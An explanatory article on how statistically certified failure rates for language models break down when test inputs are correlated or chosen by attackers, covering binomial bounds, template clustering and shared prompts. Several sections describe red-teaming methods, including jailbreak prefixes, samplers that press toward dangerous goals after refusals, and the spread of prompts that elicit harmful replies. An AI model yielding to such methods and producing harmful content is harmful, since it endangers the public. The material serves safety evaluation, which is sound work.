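# Certified failure rates when inputs are correlated or chosen by attackers

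## What a certified failure rate states and what it assumes

A certified failure rate is an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often a system fails. Engineers calculate it by running the system on many randomly drawn inputs, counting the failures and applying an elementary statistical formula to the count. The method comes from reliability engineering for safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. The limit is valid only if inputs in use arrive the way the test inputs did, independently of one another and from the same probability distribution. Some users deliberately break this assumption by looking for inputs that make the system fail, sharing the ones that work and writing programs to try thousands more.

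### From passed tests to a bound

Suppose an assistant should never give out working instructions for a weapon. In each test, an evaluator sends it a prompt (the text a user types) and marks the reply as a pass or a failure. If the chance of failure is the same in every test and no result affects another, each test is a Bernoulli trial, like a coin toss.

A simple program with a fault fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault, so Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, attribute the randomness to the inputs. The *failure set* is all the inputs on which the system produces the unacceptable behaviour. Testers draw inputs from a *test distribution*, which gives each possible input a probability, and the failure probability p is the total probability of the inputs in the failure set. This probability depends on both the system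 and the distribution, so it rises if the distribution gives more probability to the failure set, even when the system is unchanged. An AI assistant adds randomness of its own because it usually picks its words by random sampling, and it may fail on a prompt once and handle the same prompt properly the next time. For such a system, p is the average chance of failure over prompts drawn from the test distribution.

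If testers run n independent tests, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson worked out in 1934 how to turn an observed number of failures into limits on p. Their upper bound after x failures is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n tests fail. Any larger p would make so good a result less likely than 5%, and so the bound excludes it. After a run with no failures only the term for k = 0 remains, and the equation shrinks to

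(1 − p)^n = 0.05, with the solution p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/n for any large n.

Now suppose the assistant passes 3,000 random prompts without a failure. The formula gives a *certified rate* of 0.0998%, which is an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure for an input from the test distribution. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Some authors use a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% of error at each end and gives an upper bound of 0.12% for 3,000 tests without a failure. Two certificates labeled "95%" may therefore not be comparable.

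### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. A system with a true failure probability of 0.1% would pass 3,000 random prompts in a row with probability 0.999^3000, or 4.97%, and a worse system would do so less often. A tester who certifies "below 0.1%" only after 3,000 straight passes will therefore certify a system that fails at least 0.1% of the time no more than one time in twenty. Estimating how likely it is that this particular assistant fails that often also requires an assumption about how likely high and low failure rates were before the tests.

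Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred to address that question directly with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and update it on the evidence. They show that if an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a program run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when the two periods are equal, so by this formula, after 3,000 prompts without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 also produce none is 50%. Littlewood and Strigini write that the Bayesian and classical answers generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. The two answers coincide in the running example if every value of p was equally likely beforehand, since the probability that p is below 0.0998% after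 the tests is then also 95%.

A failure rate of 0.1% is not small for a busy service on either reading. The certificate allows p to equal the bound. In that case, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 random prompts is 95%, and a service that answers a million such prompts a day can expect about a thousand failures daily.

### The conditions behind the number

The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. An annex to Part 7 (IEC, 2000) lists how many failure-free demands (occasions on which the system had to act) support each of four safety grades. At 95% confidence, grade 2 requires 3,000 demands and grade 4 requires 300,000. The annex attaches prerequisites to the table, which later authors have made more precise, and four of them matter for an assistant.

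The system must not change. IEC lets engineers combine operating experience from several sites only if every site ran the identical version. An assistant's version includes more than the model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the operator's standing instructions, the sampling settings, the documents the system can look up, the filters and the request routing as parts of the assessed configuration. If any of these changes, the 3,000 passes are evidence about a different system.

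Software that keeps memory between runs can make past tests a poor guide to future ones, even if it is never updated. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that increments a 16-bit counter and gives a wrong output when the counter wraps around to zero. It works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail on the next run, when the tester's confidence is highest. Ladkin and Littlewood answer this objection by restricting the method to software that is effectively stateless, meaning it starts every run from the same defined condition. An assistant can satisfy the restriction if testers open a new conversation for each test and clear anything it has stored about the user, but the certificate then applies only to fresh conversations.

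The test distribution has to equal the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs the system meets in actual use. Otherwise the Clopper-Pearson bound still holds for the test distribution, but it doesn't carry over to actual use. The standard is inconsistent about how strict this condition is. IEC asks for a test distribution "equal to" the one in operation, but for pooled experience from several sites it asks only that the profiles be similar. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that they be identical, and give the example of critical software with a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its normal function. A special combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the operating records contain no such input. If the new installation occasionally produces the combination, the software will occasionally fail, although the two profiles agree everywhere except at that one point. In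 a footnote they add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the system out of action almost continually.

Even a small difference between the test distribution and real traffic can make the failure rate in use much higher than the certified one. Suppose the certified rate is 0.1%, and 1% of real traffic consists of inputs that the test distribution never produces. If the system fails on all of those inputs, its failure rate in use is about 1.1%, eleven times the certified figure. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating such systems, explains that software has many choice points at which its behaviour changes abruptly, so a slightly different input profile may produce very different behaviour.

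The tests have to be *independent draws*, meaning that the choice of one input must not affect the probability of any other. IEC's wording is that runs should be independent "with respect to the cause of a failure". Three thousand prompts that a program made by rewording thirty originals are effectively a smaller sample than they appear, because an assistant that handles one original well will probably handle its rewordings too.

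Finally, a certified failure rate assumes that the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is a failure, detects failures. IEC asks for an "adequate mechanism", while Ladkin and Littlewood demand perfect detection, including of failures that other failures hide. Tests of assistants often use a second language model as the judge, and Zhao notes that such judges are biased, for instance towards longer answers. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 apparent passes support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A judge that always misses one kind of failure is worse, because further tests will never reveal those failures.

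The standards bodies disagree about whether software can meet such conditions. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence of this sort, but DO-178C, the corresponding document for aircraft software, does not rely on it, as Daniels and Tudor report with approval. One of their arguments is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. The example is a good warning, though more about matching profiles than about the arithmetic, because the date is one of the program's inputs and the four years of running never included 29 February.

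### How far testing can reach

Even when every condition holds, reducing the bound tenfold requires ten times as many tests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long testing would take for the most critical software. They used the binomial model with a constant failure probability per input, and noted that a probability that changed over time would make the task harder. A system that fails with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference. An observer without prior knowledge must see a billion hours of failure-free operation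 to have even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failure.

Prompts are easier to run in large numbers. An operator who can automate 3,000 tests can probably automate 300,000, which would lower the bound to about 0.001%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their argument after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) conceded that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible in simulation, but they questioned whether the test equipment and the oracle could be fully trusted. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can collect about it. For an assistant with an automatic judge, judging errors and a mismatch between the test profile and actual use will probably limit what testing can show long before the number of tests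 does.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A program can contain many such faults and still be very reliable, because ordinary use hardly ever triggers them. Zhao uses the same data to distinguish debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, testers choose hard or suspicious cases to find failures that developers can repair. Acceptance testing imitates ordinary use to estimate how often failures occur there. Testing on a collection of difficult prompts is a form of debug testing, so the failure count does not estimate the failure rate in operation unless the analyst corrects for how the prompts were chosen. A good acceptance result limits the probability that an input from ordinary use causes a failure, but it does not limit how many such inputs exist or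 how easily someone could find them.

### What certificates for language models cover

A certificate for a language model needs an answer to the question "random over what?", and recent work gives very different ones.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt and bounds its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the failure when it answers that prompt once. The only randomness is in how the model samples its reply. Two of the troublesome conditions are then easy to meet, because the tester controls the sampling and can make repeated replies independent, and there is no distribution of prompts to get wrong. The sampling settings still matter, including temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave no harmful replies to a prompt at a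 temperature of 0.7 and four to the same prompt at 1.0.

Their main contribution is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every word or word fragment, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. An algorithm directs the search towards branches where harm is likely and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. If the oracle labels replies correctly, this total cannot exceed the true elicitation probability, however poor the search was. The bound applies only to the prompt tested, not to the same request in other words.

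*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) samples whole conversations at random. For each of 68 dangerous goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, the team collected 100 questions that approach the goal indirectly and linked those with similar meanings into a network. A sampler then picks a sequence of questions by a fixed rule. One rule chooses questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak text (a passage meant to talk the model out of refusing) in front. Others move between linked questions, or move towards the goal when the model answers and back off when it refuses. Each conversation counts as one trial, so the turns within it can depend on one another without making the interval invalid. For each goal and rule, the team drew 50 conversations, had another language model judge them, and computed two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. With only 50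 conversations, a model that never fails still has an upper bound of 7.1%.

The results show how much a certificate depends on its distribution. For the cybercrime goals, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) was 2.8% to 20.5% under the random rule with jailbreak texts and 19.5% to 46.7% under the rule that reacts to refusals. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher interval under the random rule (72.1% to 93.5%) than under the reactive one (54.3% to 81.3%). These figures therefore do not approximate a single failure rate for either model.

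Wang and colleagues bound an average over sequences, weighted by the sampler's probabilities. No individual sequence has a guarantee, so their description of the bounds as covering all possible sequences is easy to misread. They use averages because, they write, some conversation in a space this large will always draw a catastrophic answer out of any model, so asking whether one exists would not separate good models from bad. The reactive rule imitates an attacker, but it is one fixed rule, and the bound applies only to people who behave as the rule does.

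### Whose operational profile?

Neither kind of certificate rests on a measured operational profile, and Zhao explains why such a profile is hard to obtain. A power plant's protection system faces a limited range of demands, and engineers can justify the frequencies of those demands from their knowledge of the plant. Requests to an assistant combine different purposes, languages, levels of expertise, earlier conversations and attached documents, in proportions that differ between users and change over time. Logs of past use help only partly, because they contain few examples of rare but important kinds of request, privacy rules restrict what an operator may examine, and user feedback is selective.

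The failure rate can depend heavily on the assumed mix of requests. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine requests in ten resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, the failure rate is about 13%. If the proportions are reversed, the same test results give a failure rate of about 41%.

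Knowing which tasks people bring is also not enough, because wording affects accuracy too. Zhao reports earlier experiments in which changing only the format of the prompt, and not its meaning, changed one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A full profile would therefore need to include how often each task occurs and how often users phrase it in each possible way. Few operators are likely to have the data on phrasing.

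Zhao proposes narrowing the claim until someone can defend it. His example covers a named version of a customer-support assistant, a stated population of customers and one billing dispute per conversation. Because the claim states these conditions, a reader can tell when it no longer applies. The operator accepts the system only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. A system with an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9% would not pass, even though the estimate is below 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and the complete method has not yet been tested in practice.

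Hostile or merely persistent users can violate the assumptions behind a certified failure rate in three ways. One is to change the distribution of prompts. Suppose the 3,000 test prompts came from ordinary requests, but the new users ask mostly about weapons. Even if each of them asks independently and without any cunning, the 0.1% bound doesn't cover their prompts, because it was computed for the ordinary requests.

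They can also send *correlated inputs*, which tend to pass or fail together because they are copies or variants of one prompt. When a prompt that works spreads through a forum, failures arrive in bursts, even if the long-run average still matches the certificate. If the inputs in the original test were also correlated, 3,000 passes carry less information than the formula assumes.

An *adaptive attacker* uses earlier results to choose the next input, for example by changing a prompt after a refusal, or studies the system's design before starting. Nobody could have fixed a distribution for these inputs before the test. For this reason, Zhao leaves such users outside his framework and asks for a separate security argument that covers the worst case.

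## Theory of correlated inputs

Inputs can be correlated even when nobody is attacking the system. A tester may fill one template with thirty nouns, and a company may send thousands of requests that all start with the same standard letter. This correlation makes a poor system more likely to pass a test with no failures, and it makes the number of failures in use harder to predict.

### Why failures come in groups

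*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) distinguishes the failure rate, which is the share of all inputs that fail, from the failure pattern, which is where those inputs lie. The studies collected in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) often found that failing inputs formed contiguous regions. Some regions were compact and others were long, narrow strips, though some programs failed only at scattered points.

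The shape of the failure set does not matter to a tester who draws inputs independently, because each draw lands in the set with probability p wherever the set lies. It matters when each input resembles the one before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a system's inputs as a path that can run through a failure region, so that one failure leads to several. An aircraft's control software might meet such a run of difficult inputs in turbulent air. The follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), mentions that a first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Something similar can happen in a long conversation with an assistant, because the model's earlier replies become part of its later input.

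Some evidence suggests that language models also tend to fail on groups of similar inputs. *ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for these groups in an embedding space, a numerical map that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) sorted the failures of an assistant that operates devices into six types, and an expert judged them realistic. In the most common type, the assistant skipped part of a request, particularly when the request involved several components or unusual wording. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) tested 46 prompt templates and found more failures on a fixed budget by choosing varied inputs, as we would expect if similar inputs fail together. It is less clear how well results on similar prompts predict a prompt's failures, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden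 Failure Discovery* (2026) still treats this link as a hypothesis.

Safety tests make the problem worse because their prompts are so alike. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, are near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) found heavy overlap in many other benchmarks, both in the text of the prompts and in how the items rank different models. Overlap in rankings is more worrying for a certificate, because two prompts can share most of their words and still test different things.

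### A model in which failures follow failures

To see what correlation does to a long run of passes, Salako and Zhao use a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters. The failure rate x is the chance that any given test fails, and λ is the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. The overall rate has to stay at x from one test to the next, so failures that follow failures (xλ) and failures that follow successes must add up to x. The chance of a failure after a success is therefore

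(1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

A run of n successes requires a success on the first test and then n − 1 successes that each follow a success. Its probability is

L(x, λ; n) = (1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, a failure does not change the probability that the next test fails, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster. The correlation between neighbouring tests is (λ − x)/(1 − x).

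An assistant that fails on 0.1% of prompts passes 3,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time if the tests are independent, but about 74% of the time if λ = 0.9. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but with λ = 0.9 failures come in runs that average ten. A new run starts only about once in 10,000 tests, so a series of 3,000 will usually fall between two runs.

A tester who knew that λ was 0.9 could correct for it by setting L equal to 0.05 and solving for x. This gives an upper bound of about 0.99%, ten times the certified rate. The bound gets weaker as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the whole series passes with probability 1 − x, however long it is. Three thousand passes then support the same 95% upper bound as one pass.

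### When more passes lower confidence

In practice nobody knows λ. Salako and Zhao let the assessor be unsure about it and use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which is a probability distribution over all combinations of x and λ. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that leaves the least confidence after the tests.

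Their example comes from nuclear safety, where the target is a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. Three assessors have priors for the failure probability x with a mean of exactly 1 in 10,000, and they start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each assessor also gives a 5% chance that successive tests are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated, meaning that one failure makes another less likely.

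As failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence at first almost matches what an assessor would get by assuming independence. Then it grows more slowly, reaches a peak and falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens whenever the assessor gives any positive probability to positive correlation, provided the prior for x is continuous and so gives zero probability to the system being perfect. Doubts about negative correlation had no noticeable effect, because a long run without failures is already strong evidence against it.

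A simplified example shows how more good results can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an assistant's failure rate is below 0.1%, and considers only three possibilities:

- The tests are independent and the rate is 0.01% (prior probability 75%).
- The tests are independent and the rate is 1% (20%).
- The tests are perfectly correlated and the rate is just above 0.1% (5%).

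Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Prompts passed without a failure | Confidence that the rate is below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 300 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 3,000 | 92% |
| 30,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% |

The first few hundred passes raise confidence because they nearly rule out a bad system with independent tests. The main remaining explanations are a good system with independent tests and a system whose tests are perfectly correlated. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 prompts will probably fail somewhere in 30,000 independent tests, whereas perfect correlation makes an endless run of passes almost certain. So as the run of passes grows, it increasingly suggests that the test is faulty.

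Salako and Zhao give ordinary reasons why correlation might be close to perfect. The test generator may happen to produce only easy inputs, or the oracle may be wrong and miss the failures. More tests of the same kind would not fix either problem.

The fall in confidence depends on the method's pessimism, because the worst-case prior places all the doubt about positive correlation at exactly λ = 1. If the assessor in the simplified example could rule out any λ above 0.9, the third possibility would lose credibility about as fast as the first, and confidence would level off near 94%. Evidence that limits λ, such as a check that the judge catches deliberately planted failures, can therefore be more useful than another 30,000 prompts.

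The follow-up paper shows how much turns on whether the system could be perfect. If the assessor gives probability θ to a system with no faults at all and φ to positive correlation, conservative confidence in a bound b no longer collapses. It climbs towards a ceiling of

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ).

With θ = 70%, φ = 5% and a bound of 1 in 10,000, the ceiling on confidence is about 93%, so no number of passed tests could bring the assessor to 95%. An assessor might reasonably believe there is some chance that a simple reactor protection program is perfect. Salako and Zhao don't assume this for self-driving cars, because the cars' software relies on machine learning, and the same reasoning applies to assistants.

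If the assessor rules out a fault-free system, a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of the follow-up's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain of independence gets a 99% upper bound of 0.0047% on the failure rate. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a 0.35% chance, the bound rises to 10%, about 2,000 times higher. Salako and Zhao add that assuming independence is not always so optimistic, and that the two bounds stay close when the doubt is small enough or the system may be fault-free.

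A few test failures can help build confidence in a system. Perfectly correlated tests would all pass or all fail, so a mix of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation, and a long run of later successes can then raise confidence towards certainty. However, each additional failure greatly increases the number of successes needed. If the failures are isolated and the assessor initially considers positive correlation at least as likely as the system meeting its engineering goal, conservative confidence stays at zero however many tests follow.

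Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model treats all failures as one kind and gives every pair of successive tests the same correlation. It cannot represent a software update that changes the failure rate, or periodic stress such as seasonal bad weather. How to choose the prior also remains unsolved. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) repeat the warning that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. They stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

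### Templates and the effective sample size

In the Klotz model, each test result depends on the one before it. That suits a machine whose surroundings change gradually, but thirty prompts made from one template are related regardless of the order in which the tester runs them. Survey statisticians have long had a method for such groups, because people in the same household tend to give similar answers.

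Suppose each template has its own failure probability θ. If θ varies between templates, two prompts from the same template will tend to agree. The correlation between their outcomes, ρ, is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. It is 0 if every template is equally risky and 1 if each template always fails or always passes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, who apply the idea to repeated answers from one model, set out the consequence for a group of m tests. The expected number of failures stays the same, but its variance grows by the *design effect*,

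1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

If the 3,000 prompts came from 100 templates with 30 prompts each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample size is about 194. The zero-failure formula then gives a bound of about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Adding more prompts from the same templates would hardly lower the bound. Bay and Yearick show that a group is never worth more than 1/ρ independent tests, so 100 templates at ρ = 0.5 are worth at most 200. Spreading the 3,000 prompts over 1,000 templates, with three prompts each, would raise the effective sample size to 1,500 and lower the bound to 0.2%.

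The size of this effect varies widely between real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, November 2024) recommended that people who test language models use clustered standard errors, which the social sciences had developed for grouped data. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three evaluations. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so the DROP questions provided about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions.

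### Why a clean result needs outside evidence

The bound of 1.5% is only a rough guide. The design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, while the zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which ρ does not determine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a study of tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, therefore calls the substitution a first-order heuristic. Kaur notes that the exact Clopper-Pearson interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, whereas an effective sample size is usually not a whole number and does not count actual trials.

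Two versions of the example, both with ρ = 0.5, show how much this matters. In the first, a few templates fail half the time and the others never fail. The 95% bound after 3,000 passes is 1.5%, close to the rough answer. In the second, the templates' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and the bound is about 0.75%. It is lower because some failures come from templates that seldom fail, and thirty prompts per template give the tester many chances to catch one. The rough answer is conservative here. Kaur prefers to model the grouping directly, for instance with the beta distribution, and to report the result beside the exact interval for the actual number of prompts.

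A better model still requires a value for ρ, and testers cannot estimate it from a test without failures. Estimating ρ means comparing how often outcomes agree within templates and between them, but if every prompt passes, all the outcomes agree and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. Miller's formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because no score differs from the average. The data look the same whether the tester ran 3,000 unrelated prompts or one prompt 3,000 times.

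When no test fails, the correlation ρ has to be estimated from other data. *What does soil-transmitted helminth elimination look like?*, a survey of intestinal worms in Japanese children, found no positive samples, so it took the correlation within regions from earlier stool tests. This gave a design effect of 1.07, which the survey multiplied by the zero-failure bound to get 0.58%. An evaluator could similarly estimate ρ from an older version of an assistant that failed more often. This is risky because the update that removed most failures may also have changed how the rest are distributed.

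Borrowing ρ from a different kind of failure is also risky. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that a dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In one document collection, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the middle of the distribution and about 621 for a cutoff near the top. The effective size for a cutoff depends on whether members of a group tend to fall on the same side of it, and correlation between their scores can be a poor substitute for measuring this. In a set of reading-comprehension questions, scores within a paragraph had almost no correlation, but there was a clear correlation in whether they exceeded a high cutoff. A ρ measured on mildly rude replies may therefore be wrong for weapon instructions, even if the prompts and templates are the same.

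### Prompts or responses?

Repeated sampling also creates groups. If a tester sends every prompt five times, the five replies to each prompt form a group, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they came from separate questions. Kaur's July 2026 paper shows how this affects a published safety result. In the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

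Kaur treats the prompt as the unit and calculates an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so the rate per response cannot be calculated. If each of the four prompts produced at least one harmful response, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the responses. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of correlation within a group.

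Kaur suggests that developers state the unit of analysis and either ρ or the effective sample size, which they could calculate from data they already have. Few do this. In a preliminary review of nine public developer documents, she found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none that gave the information needed to account for dependence.

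### The same prompt ten thousand times

Now suppose the certificate is sound. The testers drew their prompts independently, the test distribution matches the operational profile, and the true failure rate is 0.1%. The service receives a million requests a day. On some days, all the requests are independent draws. On others, 100 independently drawn prompts spread through offices and group chats, and each is sent 10,000 times in total. Assume for the moment that a prompt either always fails or never does.

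| | A million independent requests | 100 prompts, 10,000 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 3,161 |
| Chance of no failures | practically zero | 90.5% |
| Chance of at least 10,000 failures | practically zero | 9.5% |

The expected number of failures is the same for correlated and independent requests, because each request, taken alone, is still a draw from the test distribution and fails with probability 0.1%, and expectations add even when events are dependent. The variance, however, grows with correlation. With 10,000 perfectly correlated copies, it is 10,000 times larger than with independent requests (a design effect of 10,000), so the standard deviation is 100 times larger.

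With independent requests, an operator would see between about 940 and 1,060 failures on nearly every day and could staff a response team accordingly. With copied prompts, about nine days in ten have no failures (0.999^100), and the rest have at least 10,000. On about one day in 200, two or more of the prompts fail, causing at least 20,000 failures. Hardly any day would have close to 1,000 failures, although the average over many days would still settle near that number if each day brought a fresh random set of prompts.

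Short runs of failures do far less harm than mass copying, because clusters of ten largely average out over a million requests, unlike clusters of 10,000. In the Klotz model with λ = 0.9, where failures come in runs of about ten, the standard deviation of the number of failures in a million requests is roughly 140.

Real copies don't always share an outcome, because an assistant samples its replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over 20 replies to the same prompt in 92.5% of cases. Suppose that one prompt in 500 has an elicitation probability of one half and the others never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of a day without failures drops to 82%, and a bad day usually brings about 5,000 failures instead of 10,000. At the other extreme, if every prompt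 had an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the copies would behave like independent requests and the bursts would disappear.

Days without failures can also mislead an operator who uses the service's own record as evidence. A million independent requests without a failure would support an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate. But if the requests were copies of 100 prompts, each of which always passes or always fails, they would support a bound of 3%, the same as 100 independent tests.

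Whether bursts of failures are worse than a steady trickle depends on the kind of failure. If one leaked recipe does all the damage, an operator may prefer copied prompts, because at the same average failure rate, positive correlation lowers the chance of any failure at all. But ten thousand wrong medical answers in one afternoon might be harder to handle than the same number spread over ten days. Copying changes the spread of the number of failures but not the mean given by the certificate, provided people choose what to copy without regard to whether it makes the system fail. If they pass on only the prompts that do, the mean rises too.

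## Theory of inputs chosen to cause failure

A certified failure rate is an average over the test distribution, so it doesn't describe how often a system fails when people choose inputs because they cause failures. The size of the error depends on what an attacker can do. Making many random attempts helps an attacker, and reusing a prompt that worked helps far more. An attacker who can also learn from the replies may need only about 20 attempts to find a fault that 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss.

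### Trying more than once

The weakest attacker draws prompts from the test distribution, as the testers did, but can make N attempts and needs only one failure. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so this attacker succeeds with probability at most Np. At p = 0.1%, the chance of success in 100 attempts is at most 10%. If the attempts are independent, the exact chance is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

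If a prompt drawn from a given distribution succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most Np, even if the attempts are correlated. Positive correlation lowers this chance, so an attacker limited to this distribution does best with varied prompts. When p is 0.1%, the bound reaches 100% at 1,000 attempts and becomes useless, while the exact chance for independent attempts is 63%.

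The failure rate per attempt is still 0.1%, but the attacker cares whether an *attack campaign* (all the attempts one attacker or team makes at one goal within a stated budget) succeeds at least once. If a thousand people each made 100 independent attempts, about 95 people would succeed at least once. The number would be lower if the 0.1% rate covers every kind of failure and each attacker wants a particular one.

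### Passing on what works

Selection raises the average rate as well. Suppose 100,000 people each draw one prompt at random, and every prompt either always fails or never does. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 100 of the prompts fail. If people then send every prompt another 100 times, the rate stays at 0.1%. If they repeat only the 100 failing prompts, they add 10,000 requests, all of which fail. The total is then 10,100 failures in 110,000 requests, a rate of 9.2%. In general, when people repeat each failing prompt R times and no others, the rate becomes

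p(1 + R) / (1 + pR).

Real shared prompts don't work every time. If a shared prompt with elicitation probability e makes up a share s of the traffic, and the rest still follows the test distribution, the overall rate is

(1 − s)p + se.

If the shared prompt makes up 1% of traffic (s = 1%) and fails half the time (e = 50%), it contributes 0.5% to the overall failure rate, and ordinary traffic contributes 0.099%. The total is about 0.6%, six times the certified bound of 0.1%. A service with a million requests a day would see about 5,990 failures instead of 1,000. The failure rate would be double the bound if the shared prompt made up just 0.2% of traffic.

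Such a prompt is easy to find. At p = 0.1%, drawing prompts at random produces a first failure after 1,000 attempts on average, and only one person has to make them. Everyone who copies the prompt afterwards starts with a success rate of e.

### Bounding the effect of a new distribution

The shared prompt is a special case of a change in the input distribution. Let q(x) be the probability of input x in the tests, r(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. The failure rate in use is then

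Σ r(x) f(x) = Σ [r(x) / q(x)] · q(x) f(x) ≤ Λ · Σ q(x) f(x) = Λp,

where Λ is the largest value of r(x)/q(x). If no input becomes more than three times as likely as it was in the tests, a system with p = 0.1% fails at most 0.3% of the time.

Bishop and Povyakalo obtained the same scaling for nuclear protection systems in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016), using classes of demand instead of single inputs. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them from the rarest of five classes, and the certified rate is about 0.1%. If ten percentage points of the real demand then move from the most common class to the rarest, the rarest class's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, so Λ is 51 and the scaled bound is 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39%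 in that class, which now makes up 10.2% of demand.

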